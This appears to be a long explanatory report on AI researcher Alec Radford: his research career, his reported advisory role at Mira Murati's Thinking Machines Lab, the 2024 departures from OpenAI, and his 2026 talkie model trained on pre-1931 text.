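# Alec Radford's advisory role at Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab

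## Who is Alec Radford, and what is Thinking Machines Lab?

Alec Radford is an American artificial intelligence researcher who was lead author on the 2018 paper that introduced GPT, the kind of language model OpenAI later built ChatGPT on. He worked at OpenAI from 2016 until December 2024. Thinking Machines Lab is a San Francisco AI company that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched in February 2025. By that spring, the company listed Radford as an adviser.

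### Indico and the move to OpenAI

Radford grew up around Dallas and studied at Olin College, a small engineering school in Massachusetts. He started a machine-learning company called Indico in a dorm room with three fellow students, Slater Victoroff, Diana Yuan and Madison May. He dropped out of college in August 2014.

His early research there was on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images while another learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. In 2015 Radford used this method to produce small but believable pictures of bedrooms and faces, working with Luke Metz, who joined Indico that year, and Soumith Chintala of Facebook's AI lab. Ten years later, Thinking Machines Lab named Metz at its launch as a member of its founding team. Radford may have become an adviser through Metz, but that is only a guess.

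### The sentiment neuron

Radford joined OpenAI in 2016 and turned from images to text. At the time, the usual way to train a program to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones was to show it thousands of examples that people had already labelled. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) instead trained a neural network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text, without giving it any labels. Its only task was to read one byte at a time (roughly a character) and predict the next. It was a recurrent network, which reads in sequence and keeps a running summary of what it has read, in this case as 4,096 numbers. Training took about a month on four graphics chips.

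The researchers then checked whether that summary was useful for anything besides prediction. Without changing the network, they ran labelled sentences from film reviews through it and fitted a simple linear classifier to the 4,096 numbers. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test, the classifier got 91.8% of sentences right. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. With only a dozen labelled examples, the classifier matched some older systems trained on the full set of several thousand, and with a few hundred it beat every earlier result.

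With so few labels, the classifier did best under a penalty that pushes it to ignore most of its inputs, which hinted that most of them were irrelevant to the task. When the researchers looked at which inputs mattered, they found a single unit that tracked sentiment, which explained why so few labels were enough. On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final value fell into two separate clusters, one for favourable reviews and one for hostile ones. A cut-off on that value alone sorted the reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 values.

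The unit could also control the sentiment of generated text. When Radford and colleagues held it at its positive extreme, the network's output read like reviews from satisfied customers. At the negative extreme, the network produced complaints, although some included a cheerful sentence or two. This test matters more than the accuracy figures because it showed that the unit influenced what the network wrote next. Sentiment helps with prediction because an angry review continues differently from a happy one, and the network learned to track it without being instructed to.

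The same paper reports clear limits to the method. On a large set of Yelp reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by little more than one percentage point as the labelled data grew ten-thousandfold. The final accuracy was 95.22%, slightly below that of a much cruder system that counts short runs of words. The network also did badly on a test built from captions of images and videos. Radford and colleagues attributed much of this to the training data, because a network trained only on product reviews learns little about a restaurant's hospitality or location. They also expected a simple classifier on top of an unchanging network to stop improving eventually. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author and co-founder of OpenAI, thought the result suggested that a model trained on more varied language might learn far more of the structure of the world than sentiment.

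### GPT and after

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that takes in a long stretch of text at once and learns which words are relevant to which others. They had used it for translation. Radford began experimenting with it soon afterwards, Erin Neil writes in *The New Yorker*. He trained a transformer to predict the next word in some 7,000 unpublished English-language books, including romances and adventure stories.

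This work led to *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, a June 2018 paper Radford wrote with Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever. Its title supplies most of the abbreviation GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer. The model is generative because it produces text, and pre-trained because it learns to predict text from a very large collection before it is given a specific task. The team then trained it briefly on labelled examples for each task, this time adjusting the whole network instead of fitting a classifier on top. The model beat the best published results on nine of the twelve tasks they tried, which included answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

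The 2017 sentiment paper credits the two-step recipe to Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, who in 2015 pre-trained a language model and then tuned it for a task. The GPT paper added the transformer, training on longer passages of connected prose, and evidence that one pre-trained model could be the starting point for a wide range of tasks.

Developers still build chatbots in roughly this order, but the later stage has grown a great deal and is now called post-training. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes it as using additional training methods to optimise a pre-trained model, and gives the recent example of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve mathematics and coding. Post-training also turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, which is how a GPT model became ChatGPT.

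Radford was lead author on three more OpenAI papers that researchers still build on:

- GPT-2 (2019) was a larger model that learned from about eight million web pages. It could attempt translation, summarising and question answering with no training for those tasks, simply by continuing a suitable piece of text, although on many of them it was still weak.
- CLIP (2021) learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million pairs found on the internet. It could then sort images into categories that a user described in words, and on the best-known image test it equalled an older network that had trained on more than a million hand-labelled examples.
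- Whisper (2022) learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours of audio with accompanying transcripts. It coped with accents, noise and unfamiliar recordings better than systems that had trained on smaller and cleaner collections.

In each case, Radford and his co-authors trained a model on a very large and fairly messy body of data, using a simple prediction task, and found that it could do things for which earlier researchers had needed purpose-made labels. This is mostly pre-training work, and it is presumably the expertise a company would want from him.

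### Leaving OpenAI

The Information, a subscription technology news site, broke the news on 19 December 2024 that Radford was leaving to pursue independent research. In its summary, the site wrote that he "had gained legendary status" as lead author of the GPT paper.

Some accounts add that he planned to keep collaborating with OpenAI and other AI developers. That would fit an advisory role, but the evidence for it is weak, so it doesn't do much to explain why Murati's company listed him a few months later. His reported aim of doing independent research is better supported, and it is compatible with the listing. An adviser isn't necessarily an employee, so Radford could take the title and still work for himself, which would have been harder in a staff job.

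Radford seldom speaks in public and is far less visible than the executives who ran OpenAI while he worked there. Most of what outsiders know about his thinking comes from his papers or from other people's recollections. His work as an adviser is hard to reconstruct because there is no series of interviews in which he might have discussed it.

Radford seems to have kept his standing at OpenAI after he left. In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared on Patrick O'Shaughnessy's podcast Invest Like the Best. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese article with a transcript of the conversation, dates it to 28 July. The episode's list of topics includes a 52-second entry headed "Alec Radford", and no other researcher has an entry to himself. This is slight evidence, and it has no bearing on Thinking Machines Lab, but Radford had been gone for 19 months, and most former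 employees don't get a slot in an interview with the chief executive.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati joined OpenAI in 2018 and became its chief technology officer in 2022. In that role she oversaw much of the work that turned the company's research into products, including ChatGPT. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, she was interim chief executive for a few days. She left in September 2024, three months before Radford, after the two had overlapped at the company for about six years.

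Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab on 18 February 2025, with about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, the French company Mistral and other competitors. The company said it aimed to make AI systems more widely understood, more customizable and more generally capable. It complained that only a few laboratories knew how the most advanced models were trained, and it promised to publish papers and code. It also wanted people to be able to adapt models to their own needs and values, which was difficult at the time. These aims did not commit the company to a particular product, and it did not release its first language model of its own, Inkling, until July 2026.

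Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public good it will pursue alongside shareholder returns. Its directors must legally balance the two, whereas directors of an ordinary company can face a lawsuit if they sacrifice shareholders' money to a wider cause. But the law doesn't specify how much weight the public good must get, and in Delaware, where many such companies incorporate, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the balance. Anthropic, another AI company with founders from OpenAI, has the same legal form.

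The voting rules are probably a better guide to who runs the company. Murati holds a deciding vote on the board, and founding shareholders' votes count for 100 times those of ordinary shareholders. An adviser's title carries no such formal power, so any influence Radford had would have depended on Murati and her colleagues choosing to listen.

Two of those colleagues led the company with her at the launch. John Schulman, the chief scientist, had co-founded OpenAI and spent a few months at Anthropic before joining her. He is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, including an algorithm that OpenAI used in the post-training of ChatGPT. Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research for post-training. The company's two most senior researchers were therefore known for work on the later stage of training. Radford was known for pre-training,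 the earlier stage, so it would have been sensible for them to ask him about it. This is an inference from the three men's careers, and the company has not announced it.

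## What was publicly said about the advisory role?

Thinking Machines Lab listed Radford as an adviser on its website in the spring of 2025, probably in March, without announcing it. It gave the same title to Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer. The news site TechCrunch was the first to report the change, on 8 April. Two days later, SiliconANGLE repeated the news in *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines reportedly raising $2B in funding* (2025), writing that the company had "quietly appointed" the two men.

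Nearly everything journalists have since written about the role is based on that listing. Neither Radford nor Murati is known to have discussed the role publicly.

### When the names went up

The company had introduced its staff much more openly. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, covered the launch on 18 February from a company blog post that presented the leadership team. A day later, Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, counted 29 people in the founding team in its article *Thinking Machines Lab*. In a Reuters story of 11 April, Tong and Hu wrote that Radford and McGrew had joined as advisers since the launch, which means they joined within about seven weeks of it.

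The more precise date of March seems to come from TechCrunch. *Former OpenAI leaders join ex-CTO Mira Murati's AI startup*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, cites TechCrunch for the claim that both names appeared that month. *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Gains Momentum with High-Profile Advisers from OpenAI* (Esther, 2025), on the Indian news site TechStory, also gives March for both. The Daily Star article gets at least one other date wrong, placing Murati's departure from OpenAI in October 2023, eleven months too early. March is still likely for both men because the two articles agree and the month falls within the window Reuters gives, though the date probably rests on TechCrunch alone.

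None of this shows when Radford started working with the company, if he did any work for it. He had been free to advise it since he left OpenAI in December 2024, two months before Thinking Machines launched, and a website can be updated weeks after an agreement is made.

### How independent the reports are

Within four days of TechCrunch's story, several other newsrooms had named Radford as an adviser. Reuters did so in the story by Tong and Hu. Fortune did so in two pieces by Garfinkle (2025), *Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion ‘seed’ funding* on 10 April and *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round* the next morning. Most of this coverage traces back to one line on one website, so it provides less corroboration than the number of stories suggests.

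SiliconANGLE attributed the news to TechCrunch, and The Daily Star attributed it to TechCrunch and the company's site. Esther's article has a picture credited to TechCrunch and describes the same quiet addition to the same page. Reuters and Fortune gave no source for the advisers. Tong and Hu cited four people familiar with the matter for the company's talks with investors, but their sentence about Radford and McGrew has no attribution. They may have confirmed it privately or looked at the website.

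Thinking Machines Lab declined to comment for Reuters and Fortune stories about its fundraising. According to The Daily Star, neither adviser had spoken publicly about the role.

The listing is still good evidence that Radford was an adviser in April 2025, and there is no real reason to doubt it. A company knows whom it has asked to advise it, and Radford could easily have objected if the claim were false, particularly once Reuters had repeated it. The news reports add nothing about what the role involved, because the reporters were all working from a name and a job title.

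Some articles also made the connection sound closer than the listing did. The Daily Star opened by saying that two former OpenAI researchers had "joined" the company, and Garfinkle counted the advisers as part of Murati's team. None of these articles reports that Radford took a job there, though a hurried reader could take him for an employee.

### What nobody has reported

No journalist has established what Radford did for Thinking Machines Lab, how much time he gave it, what he was paid in cash or shares, or how long the agreement was to last. Nor has anyone reported whether he was free to advise a competitor at the same time.

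No reports link Radford's role to safety work either, although the company had published plans for it. On its homepage, Thinking Machines Lab promised to prevent misuse of its released models, share its methods for building safe systems with the rest of the industry, and provide code, datasets and model specifications to outside researchers in alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend. The homepage doesn't connect any named person with these plans, so it is unclear whether Radford advised on them.

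This paragraph describes advisers to young companies in general and is not evidence about Radford. Such advisers usually talk to the founders from time to time, comment on technical or commercial plans, and introduce possible employees, customers or investors. Some interview job candidates or review research in detail, while others do little beyond lending their name. They commonly work a few hours a month. Many companies pay them in shares, often a fraction of one percent of the company, earned gradually over a year or two. The agreement normally covers confidentiality and may also restrict work for rivals.

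Nobody has reported that Radford received any shares, and some advisers work for nothing. At the $12 billion valuation that Thinking Machines Lab reached in July 2025, a tenth of one percent of the company would have been worth $12 million on paper. A stake that size could give an adviser a considerable interest in the company's success, even if the work took only an afternoon a month.

*Alec Radford*, an entry on the organisation chart website The Org, also lists him as "Advisor" at Indico while describing him as a researcher at OpenAI. He had co-founded Indico before he moved to OpenAI, so the title may just have marked an old connection. It evidently didn't imply that Indico was his main occupation, and there is no reason to assume that it implies more at Thinking Machines Lab.

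### A research role or a reassuring name

Murati and her colleagues may have appointed Radford to help with research, most plausibly pre-training, or because his name would reassure investors and attract recruits. Both explanations could be true, and the main evidence for choosing between them is the timing of the company's seed round, its first large sale of shares.

Thinking Machines Lab was looking for money by the time the advisers appeared on its site. According to SiliconANGLE, the news site Business Insider reported in March that the company wanted to raise $1 billion at a $9 billion valuation. On 10 April Business Insider reported that the target had risen to $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion or more. The next day Tong and Hu reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, was in talks to lead the round and that another, Sequoia Capital, was in talks to join.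 The company had no product or revenue at that point.

The deal took until the summer. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), published on 23 June, cited unnamed people who put the sum at close to $2 billion. On 15 July the company confirmed that it had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, as DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b* reported. Bloomberg's $10 billion was the valuation before the investment, and adding the $2 billion raised gives $12 billion. The company's price may therefore have hardly changed between April and July, although SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) interpreted the new valuation as a sharp rise from the $10 billion under discussion in April.

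Radford's and McGrew's names appeared while Murati was asking investors for a very large sum, and the investors had little to judge except the people involved. This supports the idea that Radford's name was part of the attraction. Garfinkle came close to making this argument in Fortune, where she wrote that "the OpenAI name commands venture dollars" and named Radford and McGrew in the next sentence. In her newsletter the next day, she included both among the "coveted names" on Murati's team.

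The fundraising target doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion within weeks of the advisers' appearance on the site, but no reporter has connected the two. Murati may have raised the target because investors were keen, or because computing power was expensive. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, attributed the sum to the company's late start against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which meant it needed both computing power and talent.

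The company's handling of the appointments is harder to reconcile with a publicity motive. It had presented its leadership in a blog post in February and could have done the same for Radford. In July 2025, its homepage advertised what its people had built, including ChatGPT and PyTorch (a widely used programming toolkit for AI), but left out GPT-2, CLIP and Whisper, the models most closely associated with Radford. Perhaps the company limited that list to the work of its own staff. Reaching investors wouldn't have required a public announcement, because Murati could have told them about Radford in a meeting.

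The advisers are also missing from much of the publicity around the completed round. *Mira Murati's AI startup Thinking Machines raises $2 billion in a16z-led round* (Soni, 2025), a Reuters report, names seven investors and mentions how many of the original staff had come from OpenAI, but doesn't name Radford or McGrew. Hinchliffe wrote that Murati had brought top talent with her but didn't name either adviser. *Thinking Machines*, a page on the website of Lightspeed, one of the seed investors, lists six co-founders under "Leadership" and no advisers. If Lightspeed had invested partly because of Radford, it might have been expected to mention him, though such pages usually list only founders and executives.

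The timing fits a research role just as well. A company that intends to train its own models has to decide in its first months what data to collect, how large a model to attempt and what computing equipment to buy. Radford had more experience with such decisions than almost anyone, and his advice would have been most useful in early 2025. Almost anything a company does in its first six months will coincide with its first fundraising, so the overlap is weak evidence about his role.

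Whatever its purpose, the listing very probably helped with investors and recruits, because people in the field knew who Radford was. A research role is plausible and would make good use of him, but there is no direct evidence for it.

### Whether the role continues

Nobody has announced that Radford stopped advising Thinking Machines Lab or confirmed since the spring of 2025 that he still does. Online reference pages still list him as an adviser, but they rely on press reports from April 2025.

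The homepage of Thinking Machines Lab doesn't clarify Radford's role. Saved text from July 2025 names no staff or advisers, and neither does the text from July 2026, which is almost unchanged except for the section on job openings. Saved text can omit parts of a page, such as a list that opens only when a visitor clicks on it. If the company did take the list down, it presumably did so for everyone on it, so the removal would not be evidence about Radford in particular.

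An adviser list that was still online wouldn't prove much either. In July 2026, the people page of Radford's first company, now called Indico Data, still described him as a researcher at OpenAI, long after he had left. Companies have little reason to keep such pages current, and an adviser whose agreement has lapsed may not ask for a correction.

The best dated evidence comes from Radford's own research. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 3 February 2026) gives his affiliation as "Independent". His co-author, Neil Rathi, lists both Anthropic and Stanford, so Radford could have added a company if he had wanted to. Researchers normally list an employer or the institution behind the work, and an outside adviser would have no particular reason to list Thinking Machines Lab. The paper is therefore good evidence that Radford was not on the company's staff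 that winter, but little evidence either way on whether he was still advising it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026), which presented a language model trained on old texts, lists no company beside any author's name.

Rathi's job at Anthropic is relevant to whether Radford's advisory role was exclusive, because Anthropic competes with Thinking Machines Lab. If Radford was still an adviser while they worked on the paper, his agreement evidently allowed him to do research with a competitor's employee, but we can't infer anything about its terms from the collaboration if it had already ended.

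By then the company had also lost some of the people most likely to have dealt with him. In January 2026, Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that key employees were returning to OpenAI, including Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz, Radford's colleague from Indico. An informal arrangement can easily lapse when the people who set it up leave, but Murati and John Schulman, the chief scientist, were still there, and either could have been Radford's main contact.

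## How does the role fit the wave of departures from OpenAI?

Radford left OpenAI at the end of a year in which the company lost much of its senior research leadership. Six of the nine people in the table below, including Radford, went on to work for Thinking Machines Lab or advise it. His advisory role fits a pattern of former OpenAI colleagues working with Murati again. The evidence that he left OpenAI over safety is much weaker.

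### Who left in 2024, and the reasons they gave

| Name | Post at OpenAI | Exit reported, 2024 | Stated reason | What came next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-founder | May | A project that mattered to him personally | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of the Superalignment team | May | Safety had lost out to products | Anthropic |
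| John Schulman | Co-founder, research leader | August | More alignment research and hands-on technical work | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September | Time for her "own exploration" | Founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | September | A break | Adviser to Thinking Machines Lab |
| Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research, post-training | September | New opportunities elsewhere | Thinking Machines Lab |
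| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | October | Independence and freedom to publish | Independent policy research |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president of research and safety | November | A fresh start after seven years | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Alec Radford | Researcher | December | Independent research | Independent research; adviser to Thinking Machines Lab |

Leike is the only one of the nine who publicly said he left over a disagreement about safety. He and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its existing computing power, according to Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*. After resigning, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised computing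 power.

Sutskever announced his exit on the same day but made no such complaint. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most tasks) that was "both safe and beneficial". Six months earlier he had voted to remove Altman as chief executive, so he may not have said everything he thought in his farewell.

Most of the others said they wanted different work. Schulman went to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, but he wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*). He left Anthropic after about five months to join Murati.

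Brundage is harder to classify. He advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were ready for AGI, and he wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He said he left because he wanted more independence and because the company's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive. OpenAI broke up his team at the same time. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, counted him as a safety departure, which fits his job but fits his stated reasons less clearly.

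Altman wrote that Murati, McGrew and Zoph had made their decisions "independently of each other and amicably", according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024). Goldman cites media reports that in October, the month after she left, Murati was already in talks to raise more than $100 million. Within five months of leaving, she and Zoph were running a company together, and McGrew was advising it soon afterwards. The three may still have decided separately to leave, but outsiders could learn little from their farewell messages about what they would do next.

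Radford's reported reason for leaving has held up better. He still described himself as independent in February 2026, more than a year after he left. But his reason comes from a report in The Information, while the other eight people in the table posted theirs themselves.

### Was Radford part of a safety exodus?

People were already talking about an exodus of safety researchers in May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. The best figures come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April after losing confidence in the company. In August he told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated their exits, and described people "sort of individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products.

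Radford left four months after that interview, but no known public statement of his supports adding him to the list. He reportedly wanted to do independent research, which is not a criticism of OpenAI, and he was known for training models rather than for work on controlling them.

He had also stayed through several earlier departures. In 2019 he and six colleagues wrote an OpenAI article about GPT-2 and its policy implications. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Sutskever, Jeffrey Wu and Brundage left during 2024, and by the end of that October Radford was the only one of the seven still at OpenAI. If he had wanted to leave in protest, he could have left alongside colleagues several times before. He may instead have left because most of the people he had worked with on GPT-2 had gone, though this too is a guess.

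Radford may have had concerns that he didn't voice, particularly as he rarely speaks in public. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. But it dropped that practice in May 2024, after the news site Vox exposed it. Radford left seven months later, so the agreements probably don't explain his silence.

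In April 2025, twelve other former employees, including Wu, asked a federal court to consider their objections to OpenAI's plan to loosen its nonprofit's control over the business. Radford did not join them. His absence is only modest evidence that he didn't share their objections, because plenty of people with doubts about a former employer don't sign court papers.

Altman has publicly compared Radford's talent with Einstein's, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. The comparison shows no sign of a quarrel, but a chief executive has good reasons to praise a researcher of Radford's standing even if they have fallen out.

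On the public evidence, Radford left OpenAI to do his own research and should not be counted among the people who left in protest, though he may have had private worries about safety there. His choice of Thinking Machines Lab could suggest a concern about safety, because Reuters described alignment as a key focus for the company. But the company also wanted to build more capable and customizable models, and nobody has reported which of its aims attracted him.

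### How much of Thinking Machines Lab came from OpenAI

Roughly two-thirds of the 30 or so people Thinking Machines Lab announced in February 2025 had worked at OpenAI, Murati's former employer, according to *Former OpenAI tech chief Murati’s AI startup comes to light* (Hu and Bajwa, 2025). They weren't all researchers. Goldman reported that Murati had hired Jonathan Lachman, OpenAI's former head of special projects, along with Christian Gibson from its supercomputing team and Mario Saltarelli, a long-serving IT manager.

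In April, Business Insider counted 19 former OpenAI employees among 38 people at the company. The share had apparently fallen from two-thirds to half in two months, possibly because former OpenAI staff were leaving or because Murati had begun to recruit elsewhere, though the figures do not establish either explanation.

Weights & Biases counted 29 people in the founding team in February, and two-thirds of that is about 19. If all 29 stayed and nine people with no history at OpenAI joined, former OpenAI employees would make up 19 of the 38. Their share could therefore have fallen without anyone leaving.

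That example implies a change in hiring, because at the earlier rate about six of the nine newcomers would have come from OpenAI. But it assumes that both newsrooms counted the same kind of people in the same way. Reuters gave round numbers for a team that the company had announced in a blog post. Business Insider may have included people who already worked there in February but weren't on that list, and it may or may not have included the two advisers. A reporter who looked only at each person's last job would also leave out Schulman, who had spent nearly nine years at OpenAI but came to Murati from Anthropic. If Business Insider missed three people for reasons like these, the true share in April was 22 out of 38, or 58%, and the fall was only about half as large as it appears.

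Radford had about 20 former colleagues at the company, including Murati, Schulman and Metz, and any of them could have asked him to help.

Schulman and Zoph took full-time posts at Thinking Machines Lab, whereas Radford became an adviser and remained free to do his own research. Because he left OpenAI without becoming an employee of the lab, it is misleading to treat his case as a transfer of staff between the two companies.

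### The movement back

Some of the people who did join Thinking Machines soon left. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta, where he had spent much of his career, in October 2025. Kahn and Goldman reported that Meta was then offering some AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

A larger loss followed on 14 January 2026, when Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz were returning to OpenAI. A day later, two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving Thinking Machines Lab, with Guy also going to OpenAI.

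The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. In public, Murati wrote only that her company had parted ways with him. Simo wrote that the three hires had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Murati reportedly told her staff that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had informed Murati on a Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that Murati fired him that Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. Zoph says Murati fired him only after he had given notice, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026).

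These accounts agree that Zoph was dismissed, and their timelines are compatible, since a company can dismiss someone who already plans to leave. They conflict over why Murati dismissed him, and the published statements aren't enough to settle that.

Nobody involved is reported to have cited safety. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with Murati's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the exits "have more to do with money than otherwise", and that the lack of a clear product plan had frustrated some staff, although the company had since dealt with that. The researcher also suggested that Simo wanted to disrupt Murati's fundraising. These claims come from one anonymous source, but the explanation about money is plausible. Young laboratories can offer shares that may eventually be worth a great deal, while OpenAI could offer high pay immediately and shares that looked closer to a public sale.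 Kahn and Goldman add that newer companies may struggle to get enough chips for their research.

When Metz left, Thinking Machines Lab lost Radford's earliest known colleague there. But Murati replaced Zoph as chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala, who had worked with Radford and Metz on image generation in 2015, so the company still had a senior executive who knew Radford's work first-hand. It is not known whether Chintala ever consulted him.

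Zoph also left OpenAI again in June 2026, after five months, according to Forlini (2026) in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*. Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat (2026) reported in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* that he said in August he would become a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. He had worked at Google for six years before first joining OpenAI, and was returning less than two years after he left OpenAI with Murati.

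### An exodus or a two-way market?

Journalists have used "exodus" loosely about OpenAI, since the word suggests that many people are leaving in one direction, usually for a common reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, covered Schulman's move, the departure of product executive Peter Deng, and a sabbatical by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who returned three months later. In September 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* still used the word, about an executive whose duties OpenAI had already divided among three others.

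The role fits fairly well with the departures of two groups, founders and safety staff. Only three of OpenAI's 11 founders were left by August 2024, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and by Kokotajlo's count almost half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone. The conflict over safety has continued. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026. They accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, while OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

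The word "wave" is misleading for OpenAI's staff as a whole. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024, while many senior people were leaving. The 20 or so who joined Thinking Machines Lab were little more than one percent of that larger workforce, though several were very senior.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people in these jobs for each one who left, compared with 22 at Anthropic and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

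A company with a high ratio of hires to departures can still lose many people. Zeki also found that OpenAI's research and engineering staff had grown by about 97% a year since 2022. Suppose a company starts the year with 1,000 researchers and engineers and ends it with 1,970, hiring 5.7 for each one who leaves. It would have hired about 1,180 people and lost about 210, equal to about a fifth of its starting staff. This is only an illustration, because the growth rate is an average over several years and the ratio is for 2025 alone.

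Zeki's method also doesn't capture the kind of loss that made headlines in 2024. It excludes managers and executives, which would leave out Murati and McGrew, and it counts every researcher equally, so hiring one new graduate would offset Radford's departure. The data come from public information, so some staff are probably missing.

Researchers move between AI laboratories in several directions. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced that he was leaving it for Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), leading researchers consider money, computing power, a company's prospects and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. A researcher may therefore leave partly over safety and partly for other reasons.

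On balance, the movement of researchers since 2024 looks more like a two-way market than an exodus, with OpenAI's early safety staff as the main exception. Radford fits this pattern only loosely, because he left OpenAI without joining another large laboratory and, unlike Zoph and Metz, had no job at Thinking Machines Lab to leave.

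## Does later work show any trace of the role?

Radford's later research and Thinking Machines Lab's main releases show no clear trace of his advisory role. The two works he is known to have published in 2026 don't mention the company, and the company named no staff or advisers when it launched its first product and its first model. The closest thing to a link is one name in a long list of acknowledgements. Radford and the company are both interested in training data and open publication, as is much of the field.

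### A model from 1930

In April 2026 Radford, Nick Levine and David Duvenaud released talkie, a language model trained on English text published before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The cut-off is 1931 because American copyright has expired on works published before then.

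The researchers hope such a model will help to separate reasoning from recall. A model trained on the web may already have seen the answers to a test, whereas one trained on text that stops at 1930 can't have seen any computer code in training. Levine and colleagues gave models of this kind a few short Python programs as examples and had them write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than ones trained on web text, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but a one-character edit is weak evidence when a model has 100 attempts.

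They also want to know how far ahead a model can predict. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. The measure rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They want to see whether larger models do better, and whether one could come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter, on its own. For now, talkie's forecasts are mostly entertaining. Asked about 2026, it described a Europe of a billion people and steamships that link London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

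For comparison, the team built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but trained it on recent web text. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but the gap shrank by about half when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Poor transcription probably explains some of the remaining difference, because models trained on standard machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

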